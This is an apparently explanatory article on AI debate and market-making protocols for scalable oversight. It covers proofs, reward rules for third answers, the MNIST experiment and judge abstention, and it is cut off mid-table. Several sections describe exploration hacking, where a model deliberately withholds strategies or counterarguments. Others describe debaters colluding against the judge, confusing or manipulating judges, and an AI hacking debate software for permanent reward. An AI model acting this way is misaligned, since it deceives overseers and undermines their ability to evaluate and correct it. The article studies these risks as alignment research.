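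For open tasks, Alice first proposes a solution, which complexity theorists call a witness, and the verifier then decides whether it works. In the caffeine example, she might have to devise and justify the plan for the review as well as carry it out. The theorem assumes that an honest Alice already has a valid solution and covers only the work of defending it. If every plan she can think of is flawed, Bob can win and the output is 0. This output correctly rejects her plan but doesn't show whether a better one exists.

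Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the protocol after training, without human judges. Users would trust Alice's answer unless Bob pointed out a flaw, and Bob would not supply an answer of his own.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover instead of two debaters for the same kind of task, computations that rely on an outside source of judgement. The verifier accepts or rejects only that prover's claim, so there are no rival answers to restrict it to.

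### Prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out a complete argument, which may be very long. In a recursive debate, the debaters instead break a claim into smaller claims and examine only one branch, as in the prime-counting game. This saves work, but a dishonest debater can exploit it with an obfuscated argument, one that contains a flaw neither debater can find.

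Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. He has to guess which range to challenge, so he will probably choose the wrong one and lose.

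*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, answers the question yes or no and breaks her argument into claims. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities that the claims are true. Alice then picks a claim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They break down that claim in the same way, and so on, until human judgement settles the last one.

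If exactly one of ten claims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will usually pick a true claim, and Bob's probability for it will be off by only 10 percentage points. If she again hides the flaw among ten smaller claims, his error falls to about 1 point. Alice earns more when Bob's error is larger, so obfuscation earns her very little.

The verifier outputs a payoff between −1 and 1 for Alice and the opposite amount for Bob. This payoff does not directly indicate which answer a user should adopt. The theorem concerns Alice's opening answer after training, and its guarantee is an average over many questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not prove the judge can tell who is right in every debate.

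The guarantee relies on arguments being stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of individual claims cannot greatly change the conclusion. The number ρ measures how unstable an argument is. If two thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ = 4. Long mathematical proofs are much less stable, because one false step can overturn the result. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an earlier definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

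With ρ = 4 and three levels of breaking down claims after the opening answer (d = 3), an honest Alice with a suitable argument can expect a payoff of at least

1 / ρᵈ⁺¹ = 1 / 4⁴ = 1/256

If Alice gives the right answer on only half of the questions, Bob can hold her average to about 1/512, plus a small error term that he can reduce with more computation. She therefore has an incentive to be right more often.

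Brown-Cohen and colleagues then show that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at equilibrium, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can. For a guarantee of 95%, ε is 1%. The theorem also assumes that some strategy available to Alice can answer the main question and all the smaller ones correctly, except on a share ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of questions, which is one in 25,600 in this example. Stability may fail on at most the same share. The theorem therefore shows that the game rewards Alice for giving a correct answer she can find, but it guarantees little on questions beyond her ability.

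| Result | What the verifier outputs | What its designers prove | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 theorem | True or false | Optimal play decides any problem in PSPACE | The two sides cover both possibilities |
| Refereed delegation | One of the servers' outputs | The client gets the correct output | At least one server runs the program honestly |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 or 0 | The honest side is likely to win, at an affordable cost | For open tasks, Alice has a valid solution |
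| Prover-estimator debate | A payoff | Alice is usually right at equilibrium | Alice is able to find the answer |

None of these results depends on forbidding the judge to give a third answer. They depend on the correct answer being available to the debaters or servers, and when it is available, the restriction is harmless.

### Answers that training never explores

A developer who wants to rely on debate would need evidence that training had led the model to the answers it was able to find. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue this. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The sketch covers an AI agent that does AI research inside a company, and it excludes questions that involve value judgements.

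The assumption that covers unexplored answers is called an exploration guarantee. This is evidence that the model is not missing a large reward by failing to try some strategy. If the judge would favour Hawaii over Alaska and Bali, a model that never proposes Hawaii is missing such a reward, and an exploration guarantee would rule this out.

Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training will not reinforce it. The model might know a good counterargument and withhold it from the humans. This is a particular problem when the same model plays both sides, because Alice and Bob may both choose not to mention Hawaii.

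One test they suggest is to keep training Bob while leaving Alice unchanged. In the vacation game, if Bob discovered Hawaii, he would start to beat her. If her reward does not fall much, this is some evidence that she was not holding back, though Bob might be holding back as well. Another test is to sample many answers from a model the developer already trusts and use the best of them to estimate how much reward the main model could gain by exploring more.

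Nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust exploration guarantee, and Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap in their argument. They also have no good evidence that training won't settle on a mediocre strategy by accident. Their argument requires that models of a practical size can play the game well, since more exploration won't help a model find an answer that is beyond its ability. It also requires people to judge the final claims well enough. If judges reward the wrong answers, thorough exploration may only help the model find those answers.

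When an argument is too unstable for prover-estimator debate, Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer. They consider this safe, but a protocol that often returned no answer would be of little use.

### Winning without answering the question

The best-answer argument assumes that the judge prefers whichever response answers the question better. Joe Collman disputed this in a 2021 post, *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*. He argued that a human judge who cares about consequences will eventually ask which decision would be best for the world.

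In his example, the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice answers "4". Bob ignores the question, describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, and argues convincingly that rewarding him would do more good than rewarding Alice. The judge knows that the answer is 4 and still picks Bob.

A forced choice does not prevent this, because Bob is one of the two debaters. Irving and colleagues' suggested instruction, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, might even favour him. Restricting the debaters' answers works better. If the only options are "4" and "5", Bob cannot offer his plan as an answer. The judge could still pick "5" for an ulterior reason, but Collman thought that in practice a fixed list of answers would probably solve the problem.

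In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the judge can read Bob's plan and act on it while still choosing "4". Collman replied that the judge rewards Bob to influence future debates. He gave the example of a judge who asks when to have lunch while the building is on fire. If one debater warns of the fire and the other gives a sensible time for lunch, the judge will want to encourage such warnings. Another commenter suggested that debaters trained in this way would probably go on ignoring questions after training ended. Collman disagreed, saying that if future training was the judge's only reason for rewarding them, he expected debaters that knew training had stopped to go back to answering.

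A more serious objection was that if ignoring questions is harmful overall, a rational judge would see this and refuse to reward it. A judge who rewarded it anyway must have been manipulated, which is a different problem. Collman conceded that his argument does not require a perfectly rational judge. But he maintained that ignoring the question will sometimes be right, and that this makes manipulation harder to detect. If honest debaters never ignored questions, a debater that did would immediately look suspicious.

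Another commenter expected extremely capable debaters to attack the judge's mind instead of offering useful information. Collman accepted that debate could fail this way but said his own objection would apply even if the judge came to believe only true things.

The objection is strongest for very capable debaters that write free-form answers for human judges. Collman was more than 99% confident that it held for optimal play with judges who care about consequences, but only 70% confident that there was no easy fix and that developers couldn't safely ignore it. He offered no experiment, and the two-option experiments can't test the objection because their debaters can't change the subject. A language-model judge might follow its instructions more strictly than a person would, but if developers train it to predict human verdicts, it could learn to make the same exception for Bob.

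Collman also saw a drawback to restricting the answers. A fixed list suits questions whose possible answers are already known. Other questions may take a long series of yes-or-no debates. Some questions contain a mistake, and the only safe response is to point it out, but a list written by someone who made that mistake is unlikely to include the correction.

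## How are debaters rewarded when the judge favours an answer neither gave?

If Alice argues for Alaska, Bob argues for Bali and the judge answers "Hawaii", the protocol needs a further rule to set the debaters' rewards. A designer could compare Alaska with Bali as if Hawaii were not an option, penalise both debaters, call a draw, always favour the same side, or reward whichever debater came closer. The choice affects what the debaters learn, because some of these rules let a losing debater gain by confusing the judge, and others give the two debaters a reason to cooperate against the judge.

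### The handwritten-digit experiment

The 2018 paper on debate tested two such rules on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues showed each image to two debaters and hid it from the judge. One debater had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false one. They took turns revealing a single pixel until the judge had seen four or six. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but they could pick misleading ones.

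The judge was a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It scored each of the ten digits, and the digit with the highest score was correct on 48.2% of images when the judge was shown four random pixels and 59.4% when it was shown six. A search program, rather than a trained model, chose each pixel for the debaters by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game and checking how the judge would score them.

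In the main version, the liar had to commit to one false digit before either debater revealed a pixel. The judge then compared the scores of the two claimed digits and ignored the other eight. In the alternative version, the liar made no commitment. The judge picked the highest-scoring of all ten digits, and the liar won if that digit was wrong. The table gives the share of images on which the honest debater won.

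| Pixels | First to move | No commitment, ten digits | Commitment, two digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Against a committed liar, the honest debater had to win nine games on each image, one for each false digit. The liar needed to win only one, so a lucky run of the search program could have decided the result. The researchers therefore averaged three runs of each game. Without this correction, the honest debater's average was 83.8% with four pixels and 87.7% with six.

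Moving second was an advantage in both versions, but a much smaller one when the liar was committed. With four pixels, moving second raised the honest debater's win rate by 17.4 percentage points against an uncommitted liar and by 2.9 points against a committed one.

### Why committing to one lie matters

The honest debater did better when the judge considered two digits than when it considered all ten, but the shorter list doesn't explain the difference. Suppose the true digit is 4 and the revealed pixels lead the judge to give 8 a score of 2.3, 4 a score of 2.0, 9 a score of 1.5 and every other digit less. In a two-way comparison, the honest debater beats a liar who claimed 9. A judge choosing among all ten digits picks 8, but a liar who claimed 8 would also have won the two-way comparison.

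For any fixed set of pixels, the true digit beats all nine false digits in separate comparisons exactly when it has the highest of the ten scores. So if the debaters revealed the same pixels in every game, the two versions would give the same win rate.

The difference arises because the honest debater can choose different pixels for each lie. Against a claim of 9, it can look for pixels that fit a 4 and not a 9. Against a claim of 8, it can choose others. If the liar hasn't committed, a single set of pixels has to rule out all nine false digits, and the liar can start by suggesting a 9 and switch to an 8 halfway through. The honest debater therefore needs different things in the two versions:

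- **With commitment:** for every lie, some honest strategy that beats it.
- **Without commitment:** one honest strategy that beats every lie.

A strategy that beats every lie also beats each one separately, but beating each lie may take a different strategy. With perfect play, commitment can therefore help the honest debater but never hurt. In the experiment, commitment added 25.5 points with four pixels and 14.5 with six.

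Announcing a digit commits the liar only if it earns nothing for persuading the judge of a different false digit. Otherwise, it could claim 9 and win by revealing pixels that suggest 8. A judge can still score all ten digits, as this one did, provided that the reward depends only on the scores for the two claimed digits.

Giving the liar credit whenever the judge names a wrong digit also requires knowing which debater is lying. The experimenters knew because they had assigned the roles. When debaters choose their own answers, the judge's choice of a third digit doesn't show which debater was honest.

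Even with commitment, the liar won 11.1% of the time, according to OpenAI's post about the experiment, mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This may be because debaters could reveal only pixels on the digit's strokes, so an honest debater couldn't prove that a digit wasn't an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The arguments that a protocol permits can therefore favour particular false answers, even when the judge compares only two answers.

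### Scoring by distance from the judge's estimate

With digits, an answer is either right or wrong. When the answer is a number, a debater can also be close. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, by Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, uses this in feature debate, its simplified model of debate. A world consists of many features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on them. The game runs as follows:

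1. The debaters see every feature and give their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. They take turns revealing one feature each, for N rounds. The judge can check a feature, so the model assumes that they reveal the true values.
3. The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is, updates on what the debaters reveal, and forms an estimate, e.
4. Debater 1 receives |e − a₂| − |e − a₁|, and debater 2 receives the opposite amount.
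5. The judge adopts whichever answer is closer to e.

Suppose that the judge's estimate is 0.6, debater 1 answered 0.9 and debater 2 answered 0.5. Debater 1 receives

|0.6 − 0.5| − |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2

and debater 2 receives 0.2. The adopted answer is 0.5. The judge's own estimate is a third answer that nobody argued for. It determines the reward, but nobody adopts it.

To win, debater 1 would have to raise the judge's estimate above 0.7, the midpoint between the two answers. Each increase of 0.1 between 0.5 and 0.9 adds 0.2 to debater 1's reward. Changes outside that range don't affect the reward, so neither debater can gain or lose more than 0.4, the difference between their answers.

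Kovařík and Carey also suggest dividing a fixed reward in inverse proportion to each debater's distance from the estimate. In this example the distances are 0.3 and 0.1, so debater 1 would get a quarter of the reward and debater 2 three quarters. Because the total is fixed, the debaters' interests would still be opposed.

### Aiming at the judge's belief

The score measures distance from the judge's estimate, so a debater does best by predicting where that estimate will end up. One debater wants to raise the estimate and the other to lower it. The debater who moves second has an advantage because it can respond to the other's last argument. For example, with the best arguments on both sides, the estimate might end at 0.4 if the debater who wants it low moves second, and at 0.8 if the debater who wants it high does. A coin toss decides who moves first, so each result is equally likely.

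An answer of 0.5 will be 0.1 away from one of these estimates and 0.3 from the other, an average distance of 0.2. Every answer between 0.4 and 0.8 has the same average, while an answer of 0.9 averages 0.3. Lemma 8 in Kovařík and Carey's paper shows that, in general, the best answers are exactly those in the interval between the two possible final estimates. This result doesn't depend on the true answer. If the truth is 0.95, a debater who says so has an average distance of 0.35 and loses 0.15 on average to a debater who says 0.5.

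The paper's starkest example uses features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer is 1 if an odd number of the first K features equal 1, and 0 otherwise (the XOR function). The judge's estimate stays at 0.5 until it has seen all K features, because a single unseen one could change the answer.

Take K = 3 and N = 2, with all three features equal to 1. The correct answer is 1. An honest debater gives it and reveals two of the three features. The opponent answers 0.5 and spends both turns on irrelevant features. The judge's estimate is still 0.5, so the honest debater receives

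|0.5 − 0.5| − |0.5 − 1| = −0.5

Both debaters know the truth, but the best answer for each is 0.5. Honesty wins only if one debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant feature alone. Kovařík and Carey prove that feature debate leads to the truth when the answer depends on no more than N features, where N is the number each debater can reveal.

In the XOR example, if the only permitted answers were 0 and 1, the honest debater would tie with a liar and the judge would pick one of their answers at random. This would remove the reward for answering 0.5 but would still not reward the truth.

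The paper mentions an extension in which the judge adopts an answer by some other rule or ignores a suspicious debate. A designer could therefore adopt the judge's estimate and leave the rewards unchanged. The game would remain zero-sum, but the answer might get worse. Suppose the truth is 0.6, the debaters answer 0.5 and 0.7, and the final estimate is 0.4 or 0.8 depending on who spoke last. Both answers are 0.1 from the truth, but the estimate is 0.2 from it because the last speaker has pushed the judge's belief beyond both answers.

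One can check for this problem by running the debate with the speaking order reversed. When both debaters play optimally, the second speaker gains the full distance between their answers, 0.2 in this case. Kovařík and Carey conclude that if reversing the order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

### Five rules applied to one verdict

In the vacation debate, the judge hears Alice and Bob and gives Alaska a probability of 0.6 and Bali 0.4, so Bob is losing. Bob then confuses the judge so much that both probabilities halve, leaving Alaska at 0.3, Bali at 0.2 and some other destination at 0.5.

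Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Under the distance rule, a debater's distance is the probability the judge gives to everything except that debater's answer. At the end, Alice's distance is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.8, so Alice receives 0.1 and Bob receives −0.1.

| Rule for a third answer | Alice and Bob before | Alice and Bob after | Zero-sum? | Bob's gain from confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
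| Ignore it | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | Yes | 0 |
| Both lose | 1, −1 | −1, −1 | No | 0 |
| Draw | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Count it for Bob | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | Yes | 2 |
| Score by distance | 0.2, −0.2 | 0.1, −0.1 | Yes | 0.1 |

The digit experiment handled a committed liar by ignoring the third answer. Confusion that lowers the judge's confidence in both answers by the same proportion doesn't help Bob, because Alaska still leads Bali by three to two. He can still win by casting doubt on Alaska alone. If Alaska fell to 0.1 while Bali stayed at 0.2, Bob would win even though the judge had become no more confident in Bali. This is desirable if his criticism of Alaska is sound but a weakness otherwise.

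A draw rewards Bob for creating general confusion, because it turns his loss into a zero. The distance rule also rewards this, but less. Dividing each probability by the two candidates' total would remove the incentive, because the result is 0.6 and 0.4 both before and after the confusion. But rescaling would also hide the judge's doubt, as it does with the probabilities of two tokens.

If a third answer always counts for the same debater, the other debater bears the burden of proof. When it counts for Bob, he can win without convincing the judge that Bali is the right answer. When it counts for Alice, she benefits from confusing the judge and Bob does not. The digit experiment used this rule when the liar did not commit to an answer, and the honest debater won less often than when the liar did commit.

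In the proposer-critic debates of Elasky and colleagues, the proposer is in a similar position, because any other answer that the judge prefers counts against the proposal. The same applies to Alice in the 2026 debate-training experiment. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning may have to work out the correct answer independently to see whether hers is right, because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. If the judge miscalculates, Alice can lose her reward because of a wrong third answer that doesn't appear in the verdict.

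The only rule in the table that isn't zero-sum is the one under which both debaters lose. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues gave their debaters would have a milder version of the same effect if their judges could assign probability to a third answer. The confusion halves both debaters' probabilities, which would lower each debater's score by one point, Alice's from −0.74 to −1.74 and Bob's from −1.32 to −2.32. Both would therefore want to keep the judge from considering Hawaii.

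### Confusing the judge on purpose

A debater may try to confuse the judge even when no third answer is available. Irving and colleagues compare this with Go, where a player who is behind may start a large, risky fight. This lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning, and only winning counts. A losing debater might likewise look for an unlikely but important argument, which would be useful, or try a misleading one.

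One suggested remedy is a graded reward, in which Alice receives a number from −1 to 1 and Bob receives its negative. Suppose Bob can argue normally and leave the judge with 40% confidence in his answer. He could instead gamble on a misleading argument that has a 30% chance of raising the judge's confidence to 60% and a 70% chance of lowering it to 20%.

If only winning counts, the normal argument is worth −1 because it is certain to lose. The misleading argument is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so Bob should use it. Under a graded reward of twice the confidence minus 1, the normal argument is worth −0.2. The misleading argument leads to an average confidence of 32% and is worth −0.36, so Bob should avoid it. The graded reward helps because the misleading argument lowers his average result, so it would not stop him from using one that raised it. It also requires the judge to report its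 confidence as well as a winner.

Bowman describes a graded reward in his 2023 talk. If the judge is 75% confident in debater A, A receives a small positive reward and B a small negative one. To keep debaters from winning by making things up, they are asked under his protocol to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or a program the judge can run.

True evidence can still confuse the judge. One construction in Kovařík and Carey's paper includes a rare problem, which would change the answer, and an equally rare fix, which would cancel the problem. At first the judge considers both too unlikely to matter. When a dishonest debater reveals that the problem is present, the judge's estimate drops from its starting value to 0. The honest debater then has to use a turn to reveal that the fix is present too. With enough of these distractions, the honest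 debater runs out of turns before making its main case. In a harsher version, each problem takes several turns to explain away. If the dishonest debater speaks last, a single problem may be enough, because the judge never hears about the fix.

Under a zero-sum reward, whatever one debater gains from confusion the other loses, so the opponent has a reason to clear it up but may not succeed. After their 2026 debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues concluded that, with current models and protocols, debate training by default leads debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes unless developers add measures that restrict the debaters. They could not fully explain why debate had kept the judge's performance stable in their own runs.

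### How shared rewards lead to collusion

If both debaters lose when the judge prefers a third answer, they have a common interest in keeping that answer out of the debate, even though the rule seems fair because neither has persuaded the judge. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, and that Alaska and Bali would each win half of the time if nobody mentioned Hawaii. Each debater then averages 0. If an honest discussion would lead the judge to Hawaii in half of all debates, both debaters would lose those debates and average −0.5 overall, so they both do better by not mentioning Hawaii.

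Penalising confusion can also suppress valid criticism. Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of winning, and Alice notices a serious flaw in Bali that is hard to explain. If she raises it, she will win 48% of the time and Bob will win 42%. In the other 10% of cases, the judge will get confused and reject both answers. The result depends on how the protocol treats those cases:

- **If they are draws**, raising the flaw is worth 0.48 − 0.42 = 0.06 to Alice, so she should raise it.
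- **If both debaters lose**, it is worth 0.48 − 0.42 − 0.10 = −0.04, so she should stay silent.

Debate relies on Alice to point out flaws that the judge would miss, so a rule that gives her a reason to stay silent undermines the method. Calling a draw avoids this problem but gives Bob a reason to cause confusion when he is losing. The same difficulty arises when a protocol lets the judge leave a debate undecided, because the protocol must still set the debaters' rewards.

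Shared bonuses can also encourage collusion. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, since training a system purely to be convincing sounds dangerous. They rejected the idea because the designer has no independent test of honesty, so two debaters could support each other's false statements, appear consistent and both receive the reward. Kovařík and Carey describe this arrangement as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me".

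Repeated debates make collusion easier if the rewards aren't zero-sum, because a debater that remembers earlier debates could reward an opponent for staying silent in one of them. In a zero-sum game, the debaters can't both gain by colluding, and Irving and colleagues note that remembering earlier debates doesn't change optimal play.

Zero-sum rewards don't rule out every form of cooperation. Irving and colleagues mention that a sufficiently capable Alice might hack the debate software so that both debaters win forever. Bob could expose her and win, but he may prefer a permanent reward. Even debaters with exactly opposite goals may agree on a plan if they hold different beliefs, just as two people who disagree about the odds will both accept a bet. This is less likely when the debaters are copies of one model, since they would usually share beliefs. Training might also leave a debater with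 a goal that only resembles winning, and two such goals need not be opposed.

### Market making

A third answer causes these problems because each debater has its own answer to defend. In *AI safety via market making*, a 2020 post, Evan Hubinger proposed a protocol in which neither model defends an answer. It has a predictor, an adversary and a human judge:

1. The predictor forecasts what the human will answer at the end.
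2. The adversary sees the forecast and gives an argument that it expects to change the forecast as much as possible.
3. The predictor makes a new forecast. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the forecast stops changing.
4. The human reads all the arguments and answers the question.

The predictor gets a higher reward when its forecasts are closer to the human's final answer, and the adversary gets a higher reward when each argument changes the forecast more. After training, developers keep the predictor and discard the adversary.

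The name comes from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs 40 cents and a trader knows an argument that will raise the probability of "yes" to 60%. With $1, the trader buys 2.5 shares and then makes the argument. The shares are now worth $1.50 on average, a profit of 50 cents. If the argument would instead lower the probability to 20%, the trader could buy "no" shares at 60 cents and make about 33 cents, so changing people's minds is profitable in either direction. When nobody can profit any more, the price already reflects every argument anyone could make.

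For an open question, the predictor assigns a probability to every answer the human might write. It might begin with 60% on Alaska and 40% on Bali. The adversary points out that Hawaii is warm and requires no passport, and the forecast moves to 80% on Hawaii. The adversary earns a large reward for this argument, and the predictor learns to predict "Hawaii" from the start. Hubinger argues that debate on open questions tests only the two most convincing positions, while market making considers every position that could convince the human.

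The two models' rewards aren't exact opposites, so the protocol needs another safeguard against strategic play. Hubinger requires the models to be myopic, meaning that each one tries to maximise only its reward for the current step. An adversary that planned ahead might release information in small pieces to earn more in total. It might also raise a forecast from 40% to 80% with a misleading argument and then refute that argument, earning a reward for both changes if the predictor didn't anticipate the refutation. Hubinger expects it to be easier to check whether a model plans across steps than whether a debater plans beyond a single debate. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), which proposes market making as an alternative to debate for groups of language models, similarly allows agents that cannot see past information, to prevent long-term scheming.

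Readers of Hubinger's post questioned whether the human's final answer would be correct. One commenter compared debate with market making on the task of adding a long list of numbers when each argument can add only two numbers. In debate, the halving method from the prime-counting game settles a list of 1,024 numbers in about ten steps. In market making, the human has no reason to trust an unproven claim about half the list, and so would have to check about a thousand additions.

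Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own forecasts. If the predictor gives 300 for the first half of the list and 250 for the second, the human only needs to check that the total is 550. This works if the predictor already forecasts shorter lists correctly. The commenter objected that, on less orderly questions, the arguments might be circular. If the predictor wrongly gives 2 + 5 = 8, that error could support 8 − 5 = 2, which would then support the first error. In a debate, the opponent could point out a short circular argument like this.

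In the commenter's other example, there are many coins and each argument can show the human only one. Say there are 1,000 coins and 600 show heads. The human counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads, so the estimate starts at 500. Each revealed head raises it by 0.5 and each tail lowers it by 0.5, so after ten arguments it must lie between 495 and 505. An accurate predictor of the human's answer will output about 500, even if it has the correct count of 600. As in the XOR example, the reward depends on what the judge will believe.

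The commenter was mainly concerned with the adversary's incentives. An adversary can earn 0.5 for each coin it reveals. If the predictor gave the true number immediately and never changed it, the adversary would earn nothing, so training might not reach that outcome. Hubinger answered that an adversary that considers how its behaviour shapes the predictor is not myopic in the sense he intended. When the commenter asked how to train a myopic one, he proposed extra oversight with tools for inspecting a model's reasoning, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether this would work.

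## Can the judge reject the answers or decline to decide?

The vacation debate can end without a choice between Alaska and Bali in three ways. Alice can win by persuading the judge that nobody can tell which is better, which leaves the question open. The judge can read a case for each destination and abstain, which leaves both the question and the winner undecided. Or the protocol can put only Alaska before the judge, who rules it incorrect without deciding anything about other destinations.

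### Arguing that a question is too hard

Irving and colleagues expected that debate would be unable to settle some questions, either because the debaters don't know the answer or because settling it would take too long. If the debaters had to answer anyway, the judge might be unable to tell a misleading answer from a true one. The 2018 paper therefore proposes telling the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified.

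Without the second condition, "nobody knows" would win every debate. Suppose Alice claims that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To win, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't offset. If he says that Bali is warmer, she can reply that Alaska has glaciers, and a judge who can't weigh warmth against glaciers should side with her. If he says that Bali costs half as much and she can't offset that, he should win.

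A board game illustrates the condition. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, disagree about which player can force a win, and the debate has room for only 100 moves. Alice says the game will go on too long to resolve. They play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the result depends on longer lines of play.

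Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones with more than 10⁴⁷. Alice can't win merely by pointing out that such long games exist, because they don't matter if Bob can steer play to an early finish.

If a judge too readily accepts arguments that the answer can't be known, debate becomes useless, because making that argument is always the best strategy. Developers would notice this, since most debates would end with an admission of ignorance. They might not notice the opposite failure, in which Alice gives a confident answer and Bob can't persuade the judge that she should have withheld it.

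Ignorance is especially hard to judge when a question involves chance. Suppose Alice argues for Alaska by describing two plausible weeks of sunshine there, and Bob describes two equally plausible weeks of rain. His example may show that nobody can settle the question by imagining particular weeks. But he could use the same tactic against a reasonable forecast. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

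### Leaving a debate undecided

The research agenda excerpted in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lets the judge stop a debate and leave it undecided, to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments.

When Alice claims that a very large number is prime, for example, Bob may know that she is wrong but be unable to say which step of her argument is false. A judge who must name a winner may well choose Alice. If the judge can abstain, they may notice that she hasn't established every step either, and leave the question unanswered instead of accepting a false answer.

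The agenda has the judge evaluate the whole argument instead of a single disputed step. It accepts that this makes some questions very resource-intensive to resolve and perhaps makes others impossible. The judge is meant to learn whatever the debater can fully justify, and some true answers will not meet that standard.

In the training runs that the update reports, the judge had to pick A or B. Its accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% as it trained alongside the debaters. When a reader asked in the comments why the experiment forced a choice, the team replied that it did so mainly for simplicity and would probably allow abstention in later work.

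The reply also explained how abstention would help. Ideally, a dishonest debater would then win only if three things happened together:

- the honest debater failed to rebut its arguments;
- the judge found those arguments sufficient;
- the judge found the honest debater's own arguments insufficient.

An honest debater would also have to meet the higher standard, which the reply conceded would make its job significantly harder. The reply accepted this trade-off because debate already assumes that honesty has an advantage. If that assumption is wrong, letting the judge abstain may only replace false answers with no answer.

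Abstention also doesn't help when the judge is confidently wrong. In early runs, before the judge was trained alongside the debater, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the right one might look correct at first glance. The judge favored this style of argument, and a judge persuaded by it would have had no reason to abstain. Training the judge at the same time removed the problem in those runs.

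### When abstention is worth its cost

Suppose a judge decides 100 debates and gets 80 right. It was unsure in 20 of the 100 debates and got only 10 of those right. If it abstains on those 20, it gets 70 of the remaining 80 right, or 87.5%.

| | Right | Wrong | Undecided | Accuracy on decided questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must choose | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| May abstain | 70 | 10 | 20 | 87.5% |

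The percentage is higher because the judge answers fewer questions, giving ten fewer wrong answers and ten fewer right ones. The increase also depends on which debates the judge leaves undecided. If it abstained on 20 chosen at random, it would get 64 of the other 80 right on average, which is still 80%.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Count a right answer as 1, an undecided question as 0 and a wrong answer as −w. The judge should then answer only when its probability of being right exceeds

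w / (1 + w)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, w is 1 and the threshold is 50%. A judge choosing between two answers, one of them correct, can always get 50% accuracy by guessing, so it has no reason to abstain. If a wrong answer is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%.

The reply in the comments raised a similar doubt about whether abstention is needed. Its author viewed debate mainly as a method for low-stakes alignment, where no single mistake does much harm and average performance counts most. Abstention matters more when one wrong answer could do serious damage. Irving and colleagues had such cases in mind when they wrote that honest ignorance is fine but successful lies could be disastrous.

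When the less confident of the human verdicts that Khan and colleagues collected are discarded, about 61 right answers remain per 100 questions instead of 88, and 4 wrong ones instead of 12. By the same scoring, discarding those verdicts helps only if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good.

Accuracy on decided questions therefore means little without the share of questions the judge decided. A judge could score 100% by answering five easy questions out of 100 and abstaining on the rest, but it would be of little use.

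### Ruling a single answer incorrect

In a proposer-critic debate, the judge can refuse an answer without a separate option to abstain. Elasky and colleagues tested how well judges do this. After the critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, the two debaters wrote two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and neither could change sides. The judge could see the problem and the solution.

The comparison was open consultancy, in which the same proposer defends its solution without a critic.

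The researchers used tasks from two collections with automatic checks. They took 976 competitive programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. They also took 120 abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid, and every cell must be right. In all five pairings, the judge was worse at solving the problems than the model it judged.

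| Debater / judge | Task | Judge's own solve rate | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy (95% interval) | Wrong answers approved, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 65.2% | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 12.5% | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) | 18.3% → 8.3% |
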